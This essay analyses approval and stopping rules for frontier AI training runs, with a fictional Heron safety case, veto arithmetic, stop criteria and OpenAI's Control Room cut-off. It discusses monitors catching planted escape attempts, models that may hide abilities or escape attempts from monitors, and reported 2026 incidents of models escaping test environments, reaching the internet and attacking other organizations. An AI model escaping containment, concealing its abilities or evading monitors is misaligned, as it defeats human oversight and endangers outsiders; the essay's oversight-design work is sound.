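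Some models are also easier to monitor than others. For example, one that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. OpenAI evaluates how easy a model is to monitor, which it calls monitorability, both during training and before release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern monitoring, but that the proposal specifies neither the threshold nor what a developer must show to pass.

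In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh for a first draft, but he has a point, because the proposal sets no pass mark and so a developer can't fail the check.

OpenAI built a central system called Control Room to stop runs. 日本時事新聞 reports that it stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier models in research also stop producing output. In the same way, reactor control rods held up by electromagnets fall when the power fails.

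The mechanism is usually faster than the people operating it. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes that an agent in training had gained limited access to the internet. A person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. This happened before the company had announced Control Room, and part of the delay may have been technical. Even so, a developer should test the whole sequence, from a realistic alert to a halted run, including at night and when the usual managers are away, and reviewers should ask how long each step took.

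### A sample case for a fictional run

Larkfield, an imaginary company, wants to start an RL run of 10^26 FLOP on a pretrained model called Heron. It plans a hold point at 10^25 FLOP and asks for approval only up to that point. Its main claim is that Heron is very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the training cluster before the hold point. Larkfield supports this with four other claims in its file.

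| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At the hold point, Heron will solve 20% to 35% of a standard set of hacking problems | Pilots at 10^23, 3×10^23 and 10^24 FLOP; the forecast for the last was wrong by 3 percentage points | The method stays the same, and no sudden jump occurs |
| **Weakest step:** a model in that range cannot escape the training environment | Outside testers and the previous model, which solves 30% of the problems, tried for four weeks and failed | Heron will be no better at escaping than these testers |
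| Monitors would catch an attempt to escape | They caught 192 of 200 planted attempts | Real attempts would resemble the planted ones |
| Staff could stop the run in time | In three unannounced drills, the longest time from alert to halt was 11 minutes | Trained staff are always on duty |

The containment claim is the weakest because its evidence doesn't cover the whole forecast. Heron might solve 35% of the problems at the hold point, but the strongest model that tested the containment solves only 30%. Four weeks without an escape also gives little information about an attacker that could try millions of times.

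A reviewer needn't reject the run over this. Larkfield could move the hold point forward to 3×10^24 FLOP, where the forecast might be 15% to 28%, and have the walls tested again with the Heron checkpoint from that stage. Or it could remove the network tools until then. The monitoring claim deserves more attention later in the run, because a stronger model may learn to hide attempts that a weaker one makes openly.

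### The objection that nobody can state the expected result

A reactor crew can write down its estimated critical position because the physics is well understood and the crew has measured that core many times. Larkfield's range of 20% to 35% has no comparable theory behind it. Critics may reasonably suspect that the range looks like an engineering estimate but is less reliable.

Westover, writing about safety cases for deploying a model, thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgements while the company presses to continue, and dangerous projects to go ahead with the reviewers' approval. He also expects the assessments to produce little strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high, and worries that reviewers could treat companies differently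 for reasons unrelated to safety. His argument applies at least as well to launching a run, when reviewers have less to look at.

A developer can avoid having to predict the outcome exactly by planning for the worst plausible one. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra when it applied its strictest rules before it had decided that the model was "Critical". The developer still has to decide what counts as plausible. For a sufficiently capable model, the worst plausible outcome will exceed anything its containment can be shown to withstand, so a reviewer who follows the method would have to refuse the run.

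Small increases in scale make forecasting easier. In the loss example, an error of 0.005 in the last pilot led to an error of 0.013 after one tenfold increase and 0.022 after two. Developers have accepted this reasoning in earlier safety policies. OpenAI's first safety framework, a 2023 draft, called for dangerous-capability tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic's policy of the same year called for them at every fourfold increase. Small increases don't help if a new ability appears suddenly within one of them.

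The expected result is useful even when it turns out to be wrong, provided the developer agreed beforehand to stop in that case. If Heron solves 41% of the problems at the hold point, Larkfield has misjudged its method and should find out why before going on. The same applies if Heron solves 12%, because the tests may be broken or the model may be doing worse than it could. The forecast range must be narrow enough that the result could fall outside it, so reviewers should reject a forecast of 5% to 90%. Following the lesson of WNP-2, staff should stop as soon as they expect to leave the range, without waiting until they have.

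These replies are fairly convincing for abilities that grow with compute and that testers can measure. They are much less convincing for a model that conceals its abilities, since its scores might stay inside the range throughout. Westover is probably right that no developer can yet make a strong case for a run in which concealment is likely and the model could defeat the containment. He expects reviewers to approve such a run, but they could still refuse it, and the company would then learn which evidence it lacks.

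## Who signs and who can refuse

A reviewer's refusal stops a training run only if the company's rules make it binding. Otherwise, staff who distrust the evidence can object in writing, but an executive can still go ahead with the run. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would let any one of several senior people block a frontier RL run, and would have someone argue against the run beforehand.

### The sign-off in OpenAI's guidelines

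In the process 卜 describes, the training team first finishes its safety case. Someone who did not write the case then prepares a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and separately estimating the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

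The leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants both to count in performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.

The most unusual part of OpenAI's guidelines is that somebody has to write a dissenting report for every case, even when everyone is content. Members of a DOE review team may record a dissent if they have one, but they don't have to produce one. OpenAI's requirement makes objecting a normal task instead of an act of disloyalty, but a critic without real doubts may produce only a few mild ones. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups thought more productively when a dissenter really disagreed than when somebody played the part. OpenAI would therefore do better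 to give the job to somebody who already has misgivings about the run.

The head of safety and the chief scientist provide the real check on a training run. The research leader holds the third veto, but it adds less because that leader is responsible for the run and could cancel it anyway. Performance reviews give the leader a reason to produce a good safety case, but they presumably also reward finishing the model on time.

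In September these were still recommendations. OpenAI called them initial guidelines and was writing a framework to codify them, though both news reports describe the company as already putting them into practice. 卜 also says the case is due before a company starts or continues a frontier RL run, while OpenAI's sentence mentions only "continuing". The difference probably matters little, since RL normally continues the training of a pretrained model.

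### OpenAI's earlier rules

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a draft released in December 2023, gave its safety reviewers an advisory role. A Preparedness team ran the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and sent them to the company's leadership and board at the same time. Leadership made the decision, but the board could reverse it and hold back a model that leadership had deemed safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). The board had briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive a month earlier.

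The April 2025 revision kept this outline, with a board committee doing most of the oversight. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adds little here because OpenAI applies it to models already in use.

The 2023 draft barred further development of a model that remained "Critical" after safeguards. This limit applied only once someone had built and tested the model, so it could interrupt a run but did not require anyone to authorize one. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company that stops on reaching the Critical level has already created a Critical model, which he considered dangerous even to have. He wanted development to halt whenever the next stage might plausibly cross the line. That rule would work at launch because it depends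 on a forecast.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's abilities called for stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards were good enough. The officer is an employee whose job is to make the policy work. Before a deployment, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.

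The officer's duties also included approving some training decisions, based on tests of existing models. This came closer to a launch gate than OpenAI's framework did, but it did not involve reviewing each new run. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, so the same person was responsible for advancing the models and judging their risks. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped an earlier pledge not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards would be adequate.

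Amodei has written that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Under the 2025 policy, holding a model back depended largely on whether he and Kaplan were willing to do so.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that can speed up AI research. The framework does not require a signature before a training run starts.

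| Rules | Who decides | Do they cover the start of a run? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 | Leadership, on advice; the board can reverse | No, only release and further development |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Senior leaders, each with a veto | RL runs, but not pretraining |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | In part, through tests of earlier models |
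| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal governance bodies | No, only release and some internal use |

### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would be below freezing overnight. They worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. On the coldest launch until then, with the seals at about 53°F, more gas had got past them than ever before. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

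NASA's booster managers attacked the reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. The engineers' evidence was thin. Gas had also got past the seals on a launch at 75°F, and nobody could say at what temperature the seals would fail. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Two engineers repeated their objections. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers in the room agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers.

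Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, would not sign the new recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it and faxed it. The NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

Mowshowitz used the Challenger launch to argue against OpenAI's 2023 framework. The framework treated decisions to proceed and to halt symmetrically, and nobody below the leadership could block either. He proposed that the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board should all have to sign before a risky deployment, or before development continued past a checkpoint. People could still disagree without using the veto. He thought this structure would have prevented the launch, where engineers could only advise and the people deciding were under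 political pressure.

He is right about the engineers, but Thiokol as a company had something close to a veto, because a senior NASA manager said during the call that he would not launch against its recommendation. The refusal held until Lund gave way to his superior at Thiokol, which depended on NASA's business. A veto therefore also has to belong to someone who can withstand such pressure. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme addresses this by keeping technical decisions away from the manager responsible for the schedule.

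Lund later told investigators that Thiokol had ended up trying to prove the boosters would fail, when it normally had to prove they were ready. The same reversal is a danger for any veto holder in AI, where both safety and danger are hard to prove. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If a head of safety had to prove danger before refusing a run, the veto would be nearly useless. They should only have to name in writing the claim in the safety case that lacks support. The training team can then see what to fix, and others can later judge whether the refusal was sensible.

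In 2026, two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company was not doing enough about security. Months later, its models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Nobody can know whether a veto would have prevented the incident, since these employees might not have been the ones holding it. As at Thiokol, though, the people who saw a weakness could only ask others to act on it.

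### What three vetoes catch and what they cost

Suppose a proposed run has a fatal flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of spotting it. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. At least one therefore catches the flaw about 94% of the time and, if each has a veto, can stop the run.

Vetoes also stop some sound runs. If each of three reviewers independently objects to 5% of sound runs, all three will approve about 86% of them (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and vetoes will stop the other 14%.

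| What it takes to stop a run | Flawed runs stopped | Sound runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer objects | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of three objects | 94% | 14% |
| Two of three object | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 22% | 0.01% |

A majority vote catches hardly more flawed runs than a single reviewer with a veto, and requiring all three reviewers to object catches far fewer. The table therefore supports individual vetoes for anyone who thinks that letting a flawed run through is much worse than delaying a sound one.

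Whether two extra vetoes are worthwhile depends on how many runs are flawed and how much worse it is to launch a flawed run than to delay a sound one. If 10 of 100 proposed runs are fatally flawed, a single reviewer stops six of them and wrongly stops four or five sound runs. Three veto holders stop nine or ten flawed runs and about 13 sound ones. On average, the two extra vetoes catch 3.4 more flawed runs and delay 8.3 more sound ones. If each mistaken stop lasts a week and leaves 100,000 chips idle at $4.8 million a day, the extra delays cost about $280 million, or $83 million for each additional flawed run caught. That $83 million is a lot, but it is less than a sixth of the $560 million that a large RL run costs, and it is a small price if the flaw would have let a dangerous model escape.

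If three reviewers each have a 60% chance of catching a problem, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one catches it is about 94%. In practice, reviewers are rarely independent. If all three rely on one summary of the safety case, they will tend to notice and miss the same things. In the extreme case, their combined chance of catching the problem stays at 60%.

Most companies would fall in between. Suppose the summary mentions the flaw in 70% of cases, and a reviewer notices it 86% of the time when it is mentioned. Each reviewer still catches about 60% of flaws. Three together catch 70%, and adding 20 more would not raise that figure, because nobody can spot a flaw the summary leaves out. If one of the three instead examines the original test records, with the same 60% chance of finding the flaw, the total rises to about 87%.

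At OpenAI, the obvious person to examine the underlying evidence is whoever writes the dissenting report. If the dissenter works only from the finished safety case, the three leaders read one account of the evidence and a commentary on it. The report would be much more valuable if the dissenter could see the raw logs and failed tests and talk to the people who ran the tests. The leaders are probably too busy to do the same, which is a reason to count their three vetoes as less than three independent reviews.

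### One accountable signer or several

Adding signatures can also make each signer less careful. The head of safety may assume that the chief scientist has checked the forecast, while the chief scientist assumes that security staff would have raised any problem. Each can later defend their own approval by citing the others' signatures.

People feel less responsible for acting when they think others could act too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

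The effect is probably weaker for the signers of a safety case than for strangers in a laboratory, because the signers know each other and each has an assigned duty.

Dilution of responsibility would have to be severe before three reviewers did no better than one. If a careful reviewer working alone has a 60% chance of spotting a flaw, and that chance drops to 40% when two colleagues also sign, three reviewers with vetoes still catch 78% of flawed runs. Each reviewer's chance would have to fall to about 26% before the three only matched the one working alone. Dilution is therefore a weak reason to require only one signature, though it is a good reason to design the signatures carefully.

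DOE avoids much of the problem by having a team review a facility and one official approve its startup. A company could combine this with vetoes by making one leader responsible for the whole run and each of the others responsible for a defined part. At Larkfield, the imaginary company planning the Heron run, the head of security might sign for the containment claim and the head of monitoring for the claim that monitors would catch an escape attempt. The research leader would sign for the complete case, including any gaps between the parts, so it would be clear who was responsible if the model escaped through a hole that nobody had tested.

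Giving the head of safety a veto may also lead a company to choose a candidate who is unlikely to stop a $560 million run. An independent expert without a veto might then be more useful than an agreeable one with it, because the independent expert would at least find the problems and try to persuade people. This is a serious objection to granting vetoes while the chief executive alone decides appointments.

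### Whom the signers work for

Everyone who holds a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for the company whose plans they may have to disrupt. Altman has no veto, but he can presumably influence who holds each post that carries one.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president while Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). If the head of safety reports to someone who also runs research, one person with a veto may influence another's pay and promotion.

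By August Saachi Jain was head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that the Preparedness team's work had passed to other teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. This could strengthen her veto, since she would hear directly from the specialists, but if she is overruled or replaced, they lose their way to influence the decision.

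Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) named four leaders in safety, ethics and related work who had recently left, including Heidecke. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, then left too. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) covers his departure and his argument in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. The departures do not show that anyone lost an argument over a training run, but someone new to a post will probably find it harder to refuse a run that colleagues have spent months preparing.

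Dissenters lower in the organisation need protection too. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment employees fired by OpenAI, told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The three were disputing their own dismissal, so this is only their account. Still, whatever the real reasons for the dismissals, employees who can't tell what might get them fired will tend to be cautious, and a cautious author would write a milder dissenting report.

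A company could make its signers more independent while keeping them in-house. International guidelines for banks recommend that the board, or its risk committee, approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. An AI company could do the same for its head of safety and let a board committee choose who writes each dissenting report.

Mowshowitz suggested adding outsiders to OpenAI's advisory group. Outsiders don't need the company to promote them, but they rely on it for information and may not know which records to ask for. They would be most useful alongside an insider who knows which records to request.

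### Whether the board should sign

OpenAI's guidelines let the board's Safety and Security Committee see the safety case, but its approval is not required. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists Altman, the chief scientist and the head of security among its first members, so some members were overseeing their own work. That September, OpenAI turned it into a committee of directors that did not include Altman and had the power to delay a release.

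Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the company's nonprofit parent kept full control only in the narrow area of safety, under commitments to two state attorneys general. The group says this area includes decisions about how soon to resume training after an incident. It also notes that employees made many of the decisions during the escape of OpenAI's models in 2026, and holds that the nonprofit must answer for those decisions. On this view, the board is already responsible for such training runs, whether or not it signs off on them.

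Asking directors to sign is feasible because a company launches only one or two frontier runs a year. Directors are not responsible for shipping a product, and signing would stop them from claiming later that they had not known. But they work part-time and usually rely on what management tells them. In the reviewer calculation, they would count as additional readers of the same summary unless they had their own technical advisers. A board that has approved a run may also be reluctant to investigate it afterwards.

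Mowshowitz raised a practical problem with the board's power to reverse decisions under the 2023 framework. In theory, whoever can overrule a decision is the one making it, but directors may learn of a decision too late or feel unable to reverse it. Routine board approval would not necessarily solve this, since directors can get used to agreeing.

Leaving ordinary approvals to executives and sending disputed ones to the board would probably work better. Only the committee could overrule a veto holder's refusal of a run, and it would have to give its reasons in writing. The committee would also receive every dissenting report in full, directly from its author. The NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch never got the chance to weigh the engineers' objections, because managers below them had already settled the matter.

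## Holding or stopping a run that has begun

An approval gate is much weaker after launch, unless the approval specifies when the run must stop. Vetoing a run that is underway interrupts work the company has partly paid for, rather than just blocking a plan. By then, the model in training is also more capable than the one described in the signed approval.

### Why stopping gets harder

Suppose a run costs C in total and the finished model is worth V to the company. H is the expected harm from finishing the model and using it, expressed in the same money. Launching pays if

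V − H > C

Once the company has spent a fraction f of the cost, stopping can't bring that money back. Only the remaining cost counts, so continuing pays if

V − H > (1 − f) × C

The table uses C = 1 and V = 1.3. The last column applies the same ratios to the $560 million RL run from the earlier examples.

| Share of the run complete | Harm above which going on no longer pays | Same limit in dollars |
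|---|---|---|
| 0% (launch) | 0.3 | $168 million |
| 10% | 0.4 | $224 million |
| 50% | 0.8 | $448 million |
| 80% | 1.1 | $616 million |

An expected harm of 0.9 would rule out a launch but would not stop a run that is 80% done. Finishing at that point costs another 0.2 and brings in 1.3, and a sensible manager considers only the costs and benefits still to come. But the company then completes a run that it would have refused to launch if it had known the harm at the start.

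A company will tolerate more harm if other people bear most of it. If it counts only a quarter of H, it would launch as long as the total harm stayed below 1.2. When the run was 80% complete, it would continue unless the harm exceeded 4.4, which is more than four times the cost of the whole run.

Managers may also commit the sunk-cost fallacy by treating money already spent as a reason to spend more. In an experiment published in 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether, as head of a company, they would fund an aircraft after a rival had brought out a better one. Of 48 people told that the $10 million project was 90% complete, 41 chose to finish it. Of 60 told that the company had not yet started, only 10 would spend $1 million on the same aircraft. In the example above, a manager who counts half of the spent money as a loss that finishing would avoid raises the limit at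 80% from 1.1 to 1.5, and would then finish a run whose harm exceeded everything the model could earn.

A public release date has a similar effect, which gets stronger late in the run. If the company stops a 17-week run for two weeks in the second week, it can still shorten later work to make up the time. A two-week stop in the fifteenth week would probably force it to announce a delay.

### What a pause costs

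The second inequality compares finishing a run with abandoning it, but a company can also pause the run, keep the latest checkpoint and decide later. Engineers routinely stop and resume large runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta was pretraining its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Hardware faults caused most of them, and useful training still took up more than 90% of the time.

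The 100,000 chips in the earlier example cost $4.8 million a day whether or not they are in use. Suppose staff can move 70% of them to other work that is worth 80% as much per hour. The company then recovers 56% of the cost and loses about $2.1 million a day on hardware.

The lost time may cost more than the hardware. At V = 1.3, the model from the $560 million run is worth $728 million. If the company earns this evenly over 150 days and a successor replaces the model on a fixed date, each day of delay loses about $4.9 million. If the successor is also delayed by a day, the company receives the same money a day later, which costs about $0.2 million per day of delay at 10% annual interest.

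| | Successor's date fixed | Whole schedule moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per day | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Delay, per day | $4.9 million | $0.2 million |
| Two-week pause | $98 million | $32 million |

The first column is closer to the position of a company that pauses while its rivals continue. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports OpenAI's view that such a company can fall behind, and that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position.

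It may be optimistic to assume that 70% of the chips can be moved to other work. A hold on all frontier training rules out much of that work, and a cluster with no internet connection can't start serving customers unless staff open connections that must stay closed for containment.

Whether a pause is worth its cost depends on what the company can learn from it. Suppose a run is 80% complete and there is a 10% chance that the model would cause harm of 5, and otherwise it is harmless. The expected harm is 0.5, and finishing is still better than abandoning, with an expected gain of 0.6. If a pause revealed whether the model was harmful, the company could finish a harmless model and abandon a harmful one, for an expected gain of 0.99. The information is therefore worth 0.39, or about $218 million, which is more than twice the cost of the more expensive two-week pause. If the tests would catch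 a harmful model only half the time, they are worth $109 million, and the same pause is barely worth its cost.

### Approvals that run out

An approval can be limited to a set period or amount of compute. When it expires, whoever leads the run has to collect the signatures again. The people who want to continue the run then have to justify it, as they did before launch.

Approval for a training run is better limited by compute than by date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, under EU rules OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revises a report if further training changes what the model can do. That interval is reasonable for a model already in use, but the RL run in the example lasts about 117 days, so it could begin after one review and end before the next. A date is still useful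 as a second limit, because it prevents a stalled run from resuming months later under the old approval.

The chips don't have to sit idle when an approval expires. Larkfield, the imaginary company, has approval for the first 10% of its Heron run and will reach that limit on about day 12. Its testers can take the checkpoint from day 9, when the run is 8% complete, and reviewers can study the results while training continues. The run stops only if nobody has signed an approval for more training by the time it reaches the limit. The drawback is that the model will by then have had a quarter more training than the checkpoint that was tested.

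### Where to put the hold points

Hold points are most useful when reviewers have good evidence and the company can still afford to stop, but stopping becomes less affordable as the evidence improves. The next table assumes that a company counts its hold points back from the end of the run, and again uses C = 1 and V = 1.3.

| A hold point at every | Share complete at the last one | Harm needed to stop there |
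|---|---|---|
| Doubling of compute | 50% | 0.80 |
| Fourfold increase | 25% | 0.55 |
| Tenfold increase | 10% | 0.40 |

If hold points are set at doublings of compute, reviewers at the last one see a half-trained model, but stopping there takes twice as much expected harm to justify as stopping 10% of the way through the run. Refusal is most realistic at the early hold points, so a company should take them as seriously as the last one.

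Widely spaced tests are risky because a model's abilities could change quickly between them. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* pointed out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A change in risk within a threefold increase was therefore conceivable, and a company that tested at every fourfold increase, as Anthropic planned in 2023, could miss it until the next test. In-context learning is only one ability, and it appeared in far smaller models, but nobody has a good reason to think that dangerous abilities must emerge more slowly.

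A company can cover the gaps with hold points tied to capability. It runs an automatic test that takes little compute on each checkpoint and pauses for a full review when a score exceeds a set level. Frequent testing makes false stops more likely. If errors are independent and each of 100 checkpoints has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false stop is about 63%. Requiring two alarms in a row lowers this to about 1%, but the run then continues for one more checkpoint after a real alarm.

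Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting and tools may reveal more capability. Reviewers at a hold point should therefore leave a margin between the scores they accept and the dangerous level.

### Stop criteria written before the start

At launch, a company in the example would accept an expected harm of at most 0.3, so stop criteria written then would use that limit. If the company waits to write them until somebody raises an alarm 80% of the way through the run, the drafters will compare the harm with 1.1 instead.

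OpenAI already writes down something similar for models it has deployed. Under its framework, the company records why it finds a model's risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A launch file could contain the same list with an action beside each condition. Larkfield's might look like this:

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Heron solves more than 35% of the hacking problems before the hold point | Pause, and review the forecast |
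| An agent sends data outside the cluster | Halt automatically |
| Monitors miss more than 10% of planted escape attempts in a weekly test | Pause within a day |
| Staff change a network setting that the escape tests covered | Pause until testers repeat the tests |

Each criterion names something that staff can observe. A criterion such as "Pause if Heron shows serious signs of danger" would be nearly useless, because a team near the end of a run would first spend a week arguing about what counts as "serious". Staff should need the original signers' consent to change a criterion, and the signers should refuse while the run is in breach of it.

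Such criteria can make the company stop when continuing would do more good than harm. If H really is 0.9 at 80%, stopping wastes 0.2. This objection would be decisive if the company could estimate H accurately and counted everyone's losses. In practice, the people making the estimate want to finish the run, and outsiders bear much of the harm. The criteria also call for a pause first, so if the cause turns out to be a broken test, the company has lost only a few days.

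### Automatic pauses

Some failures develop too quickly to wait for a meeting. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines set a time limit for acknowledging a high-priority safety alert. If nobody acknowledges it in time, IT之家 reports, the affected run should pause automatically. OpenAI also has teams pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

The 30-minute rule is the stronger of the two because ruling out an alert takes a finding, whereas a tired engineer can acknowledge one with a click and go back to other work. The rule also settles what happens when nobody is sure. Without such a rule, the run continues while people are unsure, so it goes on longer in a difficult case than in an obvious one.

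Several automated checks may examine activity before a person sees an alert. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers that come before human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

To carry out a stop, OpenAI uses Control Room, the 35-second cut-off system it announced in November 2026. 凤凰网 explains the sequence:

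1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or order a pause themselves.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
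4. The software finds the mark and refuses.

The delay arises in the third step because the software keeps a temporary copy of each permission to avoid checking every time, and that copy can be up to 35 seconds old. OpenAI is working to remove the delay. The software refuses requests by default if someone tampers with Control Room or the system fails.

Control Room acts on the model's output. That suits RL, because training soon runs out of material without new attempts. In pretraining, the model reads text without acting, so cutting off its output would presumably not stop the weights from changing. Stopping a pretraining run at a hold point therefore needs a separate control over the training job. This control is less urgent, since a model that takes no actions can't break into anything in the meantime.

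The next table shows what could happen before a stop takes effect, assuming one agent writes 50 tokens per second and the connection to the outside carries one gigabit per second.

| Time before the stop | Tokens written | Data that could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 1,750 | 4.4 gigabytes |
| 30 minutes | 90,000 | 225 gigabytes |
| 2.5 hours | 450,000 | 1,125 gigabytes |

A thief with that connection could copy more than half the weights of a trillion-parameter model in two and a half hours. OpenAI took about that long to stop an agent that reached the internet in September. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed. A working 30-minute rule would have ended it about two hours sooner. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's system now pages security staff and stops the work automatically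 whenever monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

A company could easily set automatic pauses to trigger so often that its staff resent them. Suppose a run raises ten priority alerts a day, staff can't rule out 5% of them in time, and each resulting pause lasts four hours. The run loses an average of two hours a day, or about $400,000. Engineers under pressure will want to raise the alert threshold, which is cheaper than hiring investigators but defeats the purpose of the pauses. Changing the threshold should therefore require the same signatures as changing the stop criteria.

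### Reopening the case

A safety case depends on its assumptions, and some will fail during a long run. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to 卜, a newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, must immediately trigger a prepared plan to pause all related runs. Pausing all of them matters because several runs usually share a sandbox design or a monitor, so a hole found in one also invalidates the evidence for the others, even if nothing has gone wrong there yet.

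Such discoveries are fairly likely. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that the models testing the company's containment found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. A company that tests this thoroughly will keep finding holes while other runs are in progress. It needs a rule for distinguishing holes that void the case from those that staff can repair in an afternoon. Without one, its testers will come under pressure to stop looking.

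One workable rule is to give every assumption in the case an owner and a date for the next check, because an assumption that nobody owns tends to stay in the file long after it has stopped being true. Larkfield assumed that Heron would be no better at escaping than the models that tested its containment. The owner of that assumption would compare Heron with those models at each checkpoint. If Heron proved better at escaping, the containment claim would lose its support, and the run would pause until stronger testers had tried again.

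The guidelines also say that after serious misbehaviour by a model, researchers should look for the root cause with experiments that remove one part of the training at a time or resample the model's behaviour from an earlier point. Employees can request the original records. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish the conclusions and operational changes when the investigation ends. Restarting the run is a separate decision. Identifying the cause is a reason to revise the safety case, and the signers then have to judge the revised version.

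### What other policies require during training

Most published policies include some form of testing during training, but they rarely specify who must approve the next stage. In an early comparison of three of these policies, METR found commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerged before the right safeguards were in place. Such a halt depends on noticing the capability in time, so the testing schedule matters as much as the commitment.

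The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most specific about that schedule. Companies that sign it run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose themselves, which can be defined by time, training compute or stage of development. Reaching a trigger point requires a test but no new approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of the company's compliance with the code, is looser and says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development.

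Anthropic's policy of February 2026 schedules a published risk report every three to six months, so a report may fall early in a run, late in it or between runs. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, set so that a warning should come before the model reaches a dangerous level. The same principle is good for spacing hold points, but it relies on a forecast of how quickly the model will improve between tests.

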